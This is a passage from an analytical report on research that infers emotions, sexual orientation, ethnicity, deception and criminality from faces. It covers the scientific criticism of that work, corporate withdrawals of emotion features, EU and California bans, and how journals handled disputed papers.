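Smiles are also an unreliable sign of emotion. Psychologists long took a smile with raised cheeks, known as a Duchenne smile, as a sign of real happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

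People share strong beliefs about what emotions look like. Students in several countries who were asked to pose emotions made the expected faces much more consistently than people do spontaneously. But even these beliefs vary. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society, although the theory is supposed to hold for all humans.

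As its authors acknowledged, the review is limited because no instrument measures emotion directly. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. The studies therefore relied on what participants reported feeling or on what experimenters assumed a film clip would make them feel. If a "frightening" clip caused only mild unease, the absence of a fearful expression proves little. The true link between face and feeling could be stronger than 22% suggests. This does little to help vendors, though, because they have no better measure against which to check their products.

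Barrett and colleagues concluded that the expected facial expressions are not reliable or specific enough to diagnose anyone's emotional state. They asked for more research, including work with machine learning, and did not call faces meaningless or the subject shameful. Later evidence has mostly supported their conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, a 2021 study, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

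### Measuring the smile instead of the happiness

A developer can accept all of this and reply that the software measures what a face displays, regardless of what the person feels. The notation supports this reply because, as *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* points out, the system is purely descriptive and contains no emotion labels. If a program reports "lip corners raised", a trained coder can check it. That is enough for some purposes, such as making a cartoon avatar copy its user's face.

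But most customers want to know about feelings. A manager who learns that a worker frowned for 40 minutes will probably conclude that the worker was unhappy, even if the software never labeled the emotion. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, which reviewed 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found that in some of them scientists had also inferred emotions from action units in ways that did not agree with the coding system.

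Alan Cowen and three other psychologists answered the review differently, in an article published alongside it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they thought it too narrow to study only six emotions and only the face. They proposed more than 20 emotions, expressed through the voice and body as well as the face and varying with culture and situation, and wanted to map them with large statistical models. This is a better scientific programme than matching six faces to six words, but it is also more intrusive, because a system that uses context must record where people are, whom they are with and how they sound. The extra data might reduce the harm from errors, but it might also increase the harm such a system can do when it reads people's emotions correctly.

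### What the training pictures show

If posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones, it matters which kind a program was trained on. Khan and Stinson checked random samples of 381 pictures from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, two collections that supposedly show faces "in the wild". They judged 46.5% of the first sample and 35.3% of the second to be posed. Programs tend to do worse on spontaneous expressions, so test scores on these collections probably overstate how well they work.

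The exact percentages are less reliable. Khan and Stinson counted a picture as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, or someone looking straight into the camera under bright artificial light. They also counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, although people can raise their cheeks at will. They sampled each emotion equally, but both collections consist largely of "happy" faces, so the percentages do not describe the collections as a whole.

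They also ran a program trained on each collection on a third set of faces and looked at those labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Of the people given these labels, 23.4% of white people were smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 35.6% of East Asians and 37.7% of Southeast Asians. Some of this gap could arise if the white people in the pictures smiled less often. Still, calling a smiling person angry is a mistake even when judging only the expression shown, and the programs made it more often with people who were not white.

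### Companies withdraw the feature

In December 2019 AI Now, a research institute then based at New York University, called on governments to ban emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities. It cited Barrett and colleagues' review, published that July, which had found only weak evidence that emotions can be read from facial movements.

Critics objected to the use of facial analysis in hiring. HireVue, an American company, ran recorded video interviews for large employers, and its software scored applicants partly on their facial movements. EPIC complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. Criticism had made the feature harder to keep, and the company said the visual data added little to what its software could learn from applicants' words, which it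 continued to score.

Microsoft made a larger retreat. Barrett and colleagues recorded that its website had assured customers that emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face, its face analysis service for other companies' software, would stop inferring emotions. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and evidence that the link between expression and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people. The last two reasons closely resemble the objections in the 2019 review.

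Microsoft also retired labels for gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. For these it emphasised misuse, including stereotyping and the unfair denial of services. Scientific doubts about emotion recognition do not fully explain the decision, because a smile is visible and a program can detect one without any theory of emotion.

The company kept the same capabilities for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Like the EU's exemption for medical uses, this exception is in tension with the complaint that the labels are unreliable. It can still be defended, because a wrong label does less harm when the person who receives it can easily check it. A blind user who hears that a friend looks sad can ask the friend, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software judged her face.

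Commercial and political pressure also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Fortune linked Microsoft's announcement to "intense criticism" of tools that companies had used on job applicants. In Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay, a British scholar of the industry, suggested that dropping a faulty product had been "an easy win". He asked why a company would continue with something that "does not work and causes reputational damage", and noted that European lawmakers were already drafting rules. He also warned that the promise covered only Azure Face and did not affect Microsoft's other interests in emotion, including its patents.

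HireVue and Microsoft both dropped features that they had reason to think did not work well, so their decisions are only weak evidence that disapproval can make a company give up something valuable. The decisions do suggest that disapproval can speed up the removal of a poor product that might otherwise have stayed on sale for years.

### The European bans

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not ban emotion recognition. EU data protection authorities soon called for a ban with narrow exceptions, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final Act banned it only in workplaces and education.

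Article 5 of the EU's AI Act now bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover software that analyses the wording of staff emails. It also does not cover call centres that track whether customers sound angry, but they may not track their own agents in the same way. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

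The Act partly reflects the argument about displayed expression. Its recitals, which explain the rules, exclude software that detects a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. They also exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. A haulage company may use a camera to detect drowsiness in its drivers, but not to infer anger.

Article 5 also bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A tool like Harrisburg University's would very probably fall under the ban if police used it to pick out future offenders from their faces alone. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, however. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts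 linked to a crime, or to software that predicts where crimes will happen instead of who will commit them.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment did not change the existing bans. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

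The more important change for emotion recognition was a delay. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classes it as "high-risk", so vendors may sell it but must meet requirements on matters such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU kept its ban in the year that California passed one, but the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a group of uses. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* includes emotion recognition in that group. Cooley notes that systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. A shop that analyses its customers' feelings must already tell them so and comply with general data protection law.

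### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with several other bills on AI at work (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. It also forbids them to collect employees' neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system such as brainwaves. It covers private companies, cities, state agencies and public universities.

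In their letter to the Assembly's privacy committee, the unions behind the bill gave the example of software that monitored call centre agents for MetLife and Humana to make sure they sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report showing which agents the program had corrected most often. Business groups answered that a ban would also cover useful tools, including some that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving.

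The legislature narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. Earlier versions, which CalMatters reproduces, also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, and an April draft protected independent contractors. Legislators removed those provisions but kept the bans on emotion inference and neural data. The Assembly gave its final approval by 56 votes to 8, according to GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation. Legislators seem to have found emotion inference easier to condemn than facial recognition, which many employers already use to open doors.

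Businesses also won exemptions. One covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so it doesn't cover every use by a defence company.

The law's provision on safety is less clear. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever safety is the purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026) gives a stricter reading, in which safety tools are allowed only if they fall outside the ban. The April draft expressly barred safety tools from inferring emotions, but the final text does not,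 so courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. An employer who illegally monitored 200 call centre agents would owe up to $100,000 if a court counted one violation per agent, or up to $100,000 a day if it counted one per agent per day. Prosecutors can also ask for punitive damages and an order to stop.

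### Research under the two laws

Neither law stops scientists from studying emotion recognition. Article 2 of the EU Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exemptions apply to the bans in Article 5, including the ban on crime prediction. Data protection law still governs how researchers handle images of people's faces.

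California's law does not mention research, because it regulates only what employers do to employees. A laboratory in Los Angeles can film volunteers and publish a better emotion classifier. But the University of California would probably break the law if it tried the same classifier on its own office staff, even for research. A university in Milan may train a program on volunteers to recognise boredom and publish the results, but its lecturers may not use the program to check whether their students are bored.

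## What happened to research on inferring sexual orientation, ethnicity and lying?

Researchers have also trained software to infer sexual orientation, ethnicity, lying and trustworthiness from faces. Critics condemned all of this work, often in the terms they had used against criminality prediction, but institutions' responses varied widely. Journals retracted some papers on Chinese minorities, while a study of sexual orientation passed an ethics check and appeared in a leading psychology journal.

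### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski used photographs from an American dating website and classified people as gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were seeking. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they started with 130,741 public photographs and kept 35,326 clear ones, which showed 14,776 people, all of them white.

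The two Stanford researchers ran each picture through VGG-Face, an existing neural network that recognises the same person in different photographs by turning a face into a long list of numbers. They then fitted a simple statistical model that used those numbers to estimate how likely the person was to be gay. They hoped that a network built to recognise people in any picture would largely ignore lighting and pose.

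They tested the model on pairs of people, one gay and one straight. It correctly picked the gay person in 81% of male pairs and 71% of female pairs. With five photographs of each person, those figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges were right in 61% of male pairs and 54% of female pairs.

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang explained what the 91% would mean in practice. Among 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, the 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men, and the top ten would include nine gay men. Headlines had treated the 91% as if the software could pick gay men out of a crowd. In a country that punishes homosexuality, police could use the top ten to find gay men fairly reliably. Using the top 100 would also put dozens of straight men under suspicion.

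### The journal's ethics review

The paper had already passed peer review when The Economist reported on it in September 2017. The advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called it "junk science". As Inside Higher Ed reported, they urged Stanford and the news media to expose it as dangerous and flawed. Kosinski answered that the paper could be wrong, but that only replication, "not spin doctors", could show it. He told The New York Times that he had met campus police because of death threats (*Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine*, 2017).

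Shinobu Kitayama, an editor of the journal, confirmed to The Outline that "an ethical review is underway" (*That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review*). The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, denied that the uproar had caused any such review and described an additional paperwork step. KQED reported that the association had checked documents to confirm that Stanford's ethics board had vetted the study. The association finished this check within about ten days of the Economist's report, and the paper went ahead.

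The timing strongly suggests that the uproar played a part. But the check covered only whether the researchers had followed Stanford's procedures. Many critics objected to scientists building such a classifier at all, and nobody at the journal publicly considered that question.

### Face shape or photographic style?

Wang and Kosinski thought their model relied partly on face shape. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb influence sexual orientation and might also make gay men's faces slightly more feminine and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine. In support, they reported identifying the gay man from the outline of the face alone in about three-quarters of pairs of one gay and one straight man.

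In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that Wang and Kosinski's model had learned how people groom and photograph themselves. They put 77 yes-or-no questions to 8,000 Americans. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if their answers matched, was right for 63% of pairs. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, close to the 71% that the model scored from one photograph. The apparent differences in face shape could come from the angle at which people take selfies, because a camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

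John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested both explanations in *A Replication Study*. He collected 20,910 photographs from dating sites and rebuilt two of the original models. The one based on VGG-Face scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Balancing the male photographs for facial hair or for glasses barely changed the result, so neither feature could explain it alone. He also found no strong link between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, which counts against the selfie theory.

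In his most revealing test, he shrank each picture to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removed every recognisable feature. A model trained on these grids still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, so it was not relying on features such as jaw shape.

Kosinski and Wang cite Leuner's work as a successful replication, but his data had a serious weakness. All his photographs of straight people came from one website, while about 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded came from a site for gay men, and about 93% of the gay women's from a site for gay women. Leuner noted that websites may compress pictures differently and that a program could detect the traces. Some of the accuracy he reported may therefore reflect which website a picture came from, much as Hashemi and Hall's network may have detected the camera.

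Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original paper, provided better evidence in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). He masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and the program could still classify people better than chance. Three numbers, the overall brightness of red, green and blue, were enough to beat chance. Gay men tended to upload brighter pictures and to wear glasses more often. These results don't rule out some contribution from face shape, but they show that style alone can predict sexual orientation to some extent.

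The original figures are also still in dispute. The statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous critique in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. The critics reshuffled Wang and Kosinski's public data, repeated the analysis and got scores below 57%, but Gelman had not checked their work. The public files also differ from the originals, because Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added random noise to protect the people in them. The critique is a reason to doubt the exact figure of 81%, but other teams have found a signal in their own sets of photographs.

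### Does publishing warn the public or advertise the method?

Kosinski mainly defended the work as a warning. He argued that companies were already selling software they claimed could read character from faces, and that people deserved to know what their photographs could reveal. He suggested to The New York Times that nobody who knew this was possible could keep quiet with a clear conscience. He and Wang also said that they had used only standard tools, and so had given no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy.

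Leuner's thesis supports the claim about standard tools. If a master's student could build a similar classifier in about a year, a security service could have built one without Wang and Kosinski's help. The claim that others were already doing it has weaker support. The firms Kosinski pointed to said they could spot terrorists or future criminals, which doesn't show that anyone was using faces to find gay people.

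The opposing argument is that the paper publicised the idea even if it taught nobody a new technique. Leuner reports that Todorov feared merely discussing such software might encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it worked. This is plausible, because an official who would have dismissed the idea as physiognomy might fund it after reading about 91% accuracy in a respected journal. According to *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), Kosinski told The Economist that he had deliberately not named the dating site, which suggests he saw some danger of imitation. Yet he and Wang posted their code and an anonymised version of their data for anyone to download.

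A warning is also more useful if people can act on it. Kosinski had some reason for optimism, because Facebook stopped showing users' "likes" publicly by default within weeks of his 2013 paper on what they reveal. But a company can't hide people's faces by changing a default setting. Dawei Wang found that masking and blurring a picture did not reliably hide the signal, and he concluded that companies and governments should take responsibility for protecting people. Kosinski and Yilun Wang doubt that any law or technology can guarantee privacy, and they say that gay people's safety depends on tolerance. In their note, they credit the earlier research with changing policy but name no change that followed the study of faces.

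The warning may also have described the wrong danger. Kosinski and Wang replied to the argument about grooming by saying that a program threatens privacy just as much if it relies on style rather than anatomy. That is true for photographs people choose and post themselves. But Kosinski and Wang also warned about street cameras, which film everyone from the same angle in the same light and would lose much of the information about style. They trained their model on people who were openly looking for same-sex partners. Gay people who hide their orientation have the most to lose and may well photograph themselves differently, and the study did not show that the software could identify them.

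The case for publishing is therefore reasonable but weaker than Kosinski made it sound. Publication probably gave persecutors little technical help, and it gave gay people little they could use to protect themselves. Kosinski said his reputation might be permanently damaged, but he had no regrets and later published similar work on political orientation.

### Recognising Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans

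In 2018 Wiley published a paper on distinguishing three Chinese minorities by their faces. The researchers photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that the highest accuracy, 78%, came from an area covering the eyes, nose and mouth. Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

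Differences in cameras and smiles, the usual technical objection to face classifiers, are less likely to explain this result because the students were all aged 18 to 22 and the team photographed them in the same pose and lighting. Critics objected mainly because the method might work. Chinese police already used cameras that alerted them to Uyghur-looking passers-by, and Kirsty Needham of Reuters found that the paper, which the Chinese government had funded, described "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

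The paper attracted wide attention in May 2019, when Os Keyes, a graduate student, posted about it on Twitter. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing Wiley to retract it that year. Wiley refused. It said in November 2019 that the article was about a technology and not its application, and that face recognition research "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". This missed the point, because the paper reported that the features it used were unsuitable for recognising individuals and useful only for sorting people by ethnicity.

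Moreau made more progress by asking about consent. One of the authors, Wanquan Liu, had worked at Curtin University in Australia. In August 2021 Curtin found that he had breached the national research code by failing to obtain informed consent or the required ethics approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. The consent form the authors sent to Wiley was undated and unsigned, and did not tell students that the research was about identifying ethnic groups. The approval letter from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper. Liu resigned during the investigation and took a post at Sun Yat-sen University in China.

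Even this did not lead the journal to retract the paper quickly. In January 2022 it published a notice, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), stating that Curtin had neither known about the study nor approved it. The journal had also issued an expression of concern, a formal warning that stops short of retraction. *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) shows that this warning was about the origin of the photographs, not consent. The researchers said they had collected them in 2014, but pictures apparently from the same collection had been used in papers from 2010 and 2012. More than five years after publication, the journal still had not retracted the paper.

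Another publisher, the engineering association IEEE, went further and retracted a separate study that used the same face database. It explained that the database had been deleted and that the authors had not answered its questions about consent.

### Why consent worked better for DNA

Moreau's campaign had more success with genetics. The Intercept (2021) reported that the journal *Human Genetics* had retracted a paper on DNA from across China because its editors doubted that the donors had given informed consent. Its publisher, Springer Nature, had retracted two other papers for similar reasons that summer and autumn. For Better Science (2021) describes retracted studies that used DNA from Uyghurs to predict height and face shape. In one case the authors rejected the retraction. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted the largest batch, 18 articles, in February 2024 over "inconsistencies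 between the consent documentation and the research reported", according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

Wiley also owns that journal, and a month later it had still only expressed concern about the Dalian photographs. Geneticists have long accepted that they need permission to study someone's DNA, but researchers who study faces have not agreed on a similar rule. ID Tech Wire reported that in a survey by *Nature*, only 40% of respondents thought researchers needed informed consent from the people in a face database, and nearly 20% thought researchers could use any photograph they found online.

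Editors can act on a lack of consent without judging the subject of the research. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted as dozens of papers come under* (2020) quotes a typical notice, which says that the authors had claimed ethics approval but did not have it. An editor can establish that from documents. Proving that a paper had helped the police oppress anyone would be much harder, and authors would contest such a finding.

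But Moreau wants more than better consent records. He told IPVM that "we should block certain types of research from China", and he has argued that journals should not reward work that is part of a system of oppression. A team that obtained detailed, signed forms from 300 students could meet the formal rule and publish the same classifier, but Moreau says that people living under such surveillance cannot freely refuse.

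Some editors may be moving towards this view. UHRP's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* describes a 2023 health study of Uyghurs in a city controlled by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation under Western sanctions. An ethics committee at Shihezi University, which the Corps reportedly also runs, had approved the study, but the journal retracted the paper within months for lack of appropriate ethical approval. If editors start to ask who gave approval and whether anyone could have refused, the consent rule could stop far more research.

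Publishers have had their own reputations to protect. Coda Story reported that Springer Nature was a "technical sponsor" of a biometrics conference in Xinjiang in 2018, after Human Rights Watch had warned about biometric surveillance there.

### A lie detector for travellers

Between September 2016 and August 2019, the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up border checks. Its most disputed part was a lie detector. Before a journey, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer an animated border guard's questions, such as what was in their suitcase. Software tracked small movements of the face and head, estimated whether each answer was deceptive, and passed a risk score to human guards. The project arranged trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

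The developers had tested an early version on 32 volunteers, some of whom they asked to lie. They reported an accuracy of about 76% and hoped to reach 85%. With so few people, chance alone could move the figure by about 15 percentage points either way. Volunteers who lie on request also have little to fear, so they may behave differently from a smuggler. An honest refugee, meanwhile, may look terrified. A journalist who tried the system in 2019 answered 16 questions truthfully, and the software classified four of the answers as false.

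Even the reported accuracy would be far too low for use at a border. If 100 of every 10,000 travellers lied and the software was right 76% of the time about both liars and honest people, it would flag 76 liars and 2,376 honest travellers. About 97% of the people it flagged would have told the truth.

Patrick Breyer, a German privacy campaigner who was elected to the European Parliament in 2019, sued that year for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In 2021 the EU's General Court overturned part of the funding agency's refusal to release them, but let it withhold much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023.

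The lawsuit was about access to documents and could not have stopped the project, which had finished four years before the final ruling. The EU grant ran for its full three years. Border forces did not go on to use the system routinely, but the criticism, the weak results and the usual difficulty of turning a prototype into a product could each explain that. The EU's later AI Act classes lie detectors for border control as high-risk but does not ban them.

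### Trust in painted portraits

Safra and colleagues' 2020 study, which had no obvious use for police or border guards, used portraits to study whether Europeans had become more trusting over the centuries. Their program used facial movements such as a raised lip corner to score how trustworthy each sitter looked. It had learned the scoring from people's ratings of computer-generated faces. The scores rose in portraits dated between 1500 and 2000, and the researchers took this as a sign of "an actual shift in social trust".

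Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest answered them in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022). They objected mainly that looking trustworthy, being trustworthy and trusting other people are three different things. A sitter may smile because smiling has become fashionable, and few people in any century could afford a portrait. The program's scores for real faces also had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings, accounting for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. The claimed link with democratic values was not statistically significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared once the analysis controlled for date.

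These faults are enough to reject the main conclusion. The charge of physiognomy adds less to the case against the study. Predicting how viewers will react to a portrait involves no claim about the sitter's character, and art historians could use such predictions. Spanton and Guest reply that a program of this kind still turns viewers' prejudices into a system, and that someone could adapt it to judge living people. They are right about the danger, but it depends on what a later user does. The study's own error was treating the scores as evidence of how people behaved.

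Safra and colleagues responded to the criticism by adding a disclaimer to their online data repository, saying that the algorithm rated only perceived trustworthiness. In a comment published more than a year after the article, Spanton and Guest complained that the article itself remained ambiguous. They mentioned no retraction.

### Which pressures worked?

| Work | Reported performance | Response | Result |
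|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 81% of male pairs, 71% of female pairs | Publisher checked the ethics paperwork | Published in 2018 |
| Minority faces | 78% across three groups | Curtin asked for retraction on consent grounds | Expression of concern still in force in March 2024; IEEE retracted a related paper |
| iBorderCtrl | About 76% on 32 volunteers | Court case over documents | Grant ended on schedule in 2019 |
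| Painted portraits | Correlation of 0.22 with human ratings | Published rebuttal | Disclaimer added; no retraction reported by February 2022 |

Papers were removed from the literature only because of consent rules, which worked best in fields that already took consent seriously. Damage to reputation hurt Kosinski and probably led Safra and colleagues to add a disclaimer, but it did not make either team withdraw its findings. None of the four cases shows a funder withdrawing support.

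The rules were harder on the Dalian study than on Wang and Kosinski's, although the students in Dalian at least knew they were being photographed for a study. Wang and Kosinski copied their pictures from public dating profiles, but their paper was safe because Stanford's ethics board had approved it.

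## Did researchers stop publishing on these subjects?

Researchers kept publishing on all of these subjects, though in very different numbers. Papers on predicting criminality from faces still appear, mostly as preprints or in minor journals. Emotion recognition remains a large field. Researchers have retreated most clearly from software that claims to detect autism in photographs of children, because publishers retracted dozens of papers that had used the same bad dataset.

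### Criminality from faces after 2020

In January 2022, a year and a half after the open letter against the Harrisburg paper, a team from universities in Estonia, Iran and the United States posted a new criminality classifier online. In *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers*, Goel, Sulaiman and colleagues (2022) took GPT-2, a program built to write text, and retrained a small part of it to sort pictures of faces. They reported a score of 0.99, meaning the program had a 99% chance of rating a random criminal picture as more criminal than a random non-criminal one. Guessing would score 0.5.

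Goel and colleagues cropped every face with an oval mask, converted all the pictures to greyscale and saved them in one file format. This dealt with some of the differences that Bowyer and colleagues had found in Hashemi and Hall's data, but the criminal and non-criminal pictures still came from different sources, which was the main problem. The 10,336 criminal pictures came from nine sources, including the Smoking Gun website and the same NIST mugshots, and none of those sources supplied any non-criminal pictures. Of the 10,336 non-criminal pictures, 10,168 came from a single database. A program that recognised pictures from that database and called everything else criminal would classify about 99.2% of the pictures correctly.

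Goel and colleagues also encrypted the pictures until no human could make out a face, and the program still scored 0.98. They hoped this would let police agencies share pictures across borders without legal or ethical trouble. The result should have worried them, because good encryption makes a picture look like random noise. If a program can still sort the encrypted pictures, the encryption is leaking information, which may have nothing to do with faces.

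Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, made the same mistake with less data. They took prisoners' photographs from the Illinois Department of Corrections and other faces from an unrelated academic collection, then cut the pictures into regions such as the ear, nose and mouth. With 500 labelled images, their best programs reached 93% accuracy. They concluded that all three programs had passed 90%, although one never got above 84%.

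In their summary of earlier research, they described Hashemi and Hall's findings without saying that the paper had been retracted, although its title in their reference list begins with "RETRACTED ARTICLE". They also described Bowyer and colleagues' critique, whose title calls the idea an illusion, as a demonstration of what AI could do to detect criminal tendencies. They wrote that ethics would "warrant separate investigation".

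*A Data-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Violent Facial Expressions in Social Crime Contexts* (Paul, 2023) also reported a neural network that supposedly detected criminal intent from facial expressions. Shafiulla and Pratyusha, at a technical college in Hyderabad, tried to infer criminal tendency from pictures of faces, apparently in 2021 or 2022.

A search for "criminality" would miss much related work. *Facial Emotion Recognition Using a Novel Fusion of Convolutional Neural Network* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied emotion recognition to young people involved in crime. Raval, Jadav and colleagues published *Criminal emotion detection framework using convolutional neural network for public safety* (2025) in *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal. *Deep learning approach to process criminality with gesture analysis* (2026) combines gestures, fleeting facial expressions and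 tone of voice to predict crimes in real time. By December 2024, there was already enough of this research for a 44-page review, *A survey of Emotional Artificial Intelligence and crimes*.

Looking for anger or stress in someone's behaviour differs from sorting people into criminals and non-criminals. A person can be angry one moment and calm the next, so the puzzle of the five photographs does not arise. But a system that treats a scowl as a sign of a coming crime has to infer the feeling from the face and then the act from the feeling, and the evidence for the first inference is already weak.

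None of these later papers seems to have caused an uproar comparable to that of 2020, when about 1,700 people signed a letter against a paper that was never published. The stigma probably falls mainly on work that outsiders notice. Goel and colleagues claimed a better result than the Harrisburg team and also suggested police uses, so content does not explain the milder reaction. But they made those suggestions deep inside a technical preprint, whereas Harrisburg University had issued a press release.

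These examples show that work on criminality prediction continued, and that some authors either did not know about the criticism or did not understand it. There are too few examples to tell whether the yearly number of criminality papers rose or fell.

### Why a review cannot measure the growth of emotion recognition

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) analysed 167 main studies, 93 of them from 2023 to 2026. Researchers therefore kept publishing after Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review and Microsoft's withdrawal of its emotion feature in 2022, but these counts alone do not show that the field boomed.

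The figures cannot support that conclusion, because Georgiou and colleagues searched mainly for papers published after 2022 and added older ones only if they considered them milestones. Suppose researchers had published 1,000 papers a year up to 2022 and 500 a year since. A reviewer who picked 93 recent papers and 74 earlier milestones would still get the same split. Georgiou and colleagues also kept no record of how many papers they found and rejected at each stage.

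A proper count would require running the same search for every year from, say, 2015 to 2025 and comparing the results with the total number of papers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. If computer vision doubled in size while emotion recognition grew by a third, there would be more emotion recognition papers, but they would make up a smaller share of the field. Georgiou and colleagues printed their search terms, which could be reused for this count, but they would need changing first because they exclude papers that mention "face recognition" or "speech emotion".

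The review does show that researchers have not abandoned the subject. It includes at least 93 studies from a little over three years, and it compares itself with 14 earlier surveys, 13 of which appeared between 2022 and 2026. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, partly funded the review through two robotics projects, so the EU still helps to pay for work on a technology that it forbids employers to use on their staff.

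Researchers have become more careful with their vocabulary. Georgiou and colleagues use "facial expression recognition" for what a face displays and "facial affect recognition" for what a person feels, a distinction similar to the one the EU's AI Act draws between detecting a smile and inferring happiness. But the uses they list for expression recognition include assessing depression, spotting stress in drivers and detecting lies, all of which require inferring the person's state of mind. Some of the studies they review make such inferences.

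New studies also repeat the old problem with labels. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) recorded the reactions of 15 autistic children as a small humanoid robot called out their names. The researchers extracted about 50,000 pictures of faces and labelled them by combining the predictions of two existing emotion recognition programs, so their new program learned to imitate the older ones. If those misclassified autistic children's emotions, the new one would repeat their errors, and testing it against the same labels would not reveal them.

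### Politics and personality

Kosinski, who had received death threats over his work on sexual orientation, went on to study political orientation. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2021, used photographs of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. His program correctly distinguished a liberal from a conservative in 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for human judges. When he compared people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell only to 69%.

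People had chosen these photographs themselves, so the program might again have relied on grooming and camera angles. Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang addressed this objection in *American Psychologist* in 2024 by photographing 591 people in a laboratory, all with neutral expressions and in the same pose. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the program's estimates correlated at 0.22 with people's political views, and human judges did almost as well, at 0.21. If the result holds up, faces carry a little information about politics, but far too little to judge any one person.

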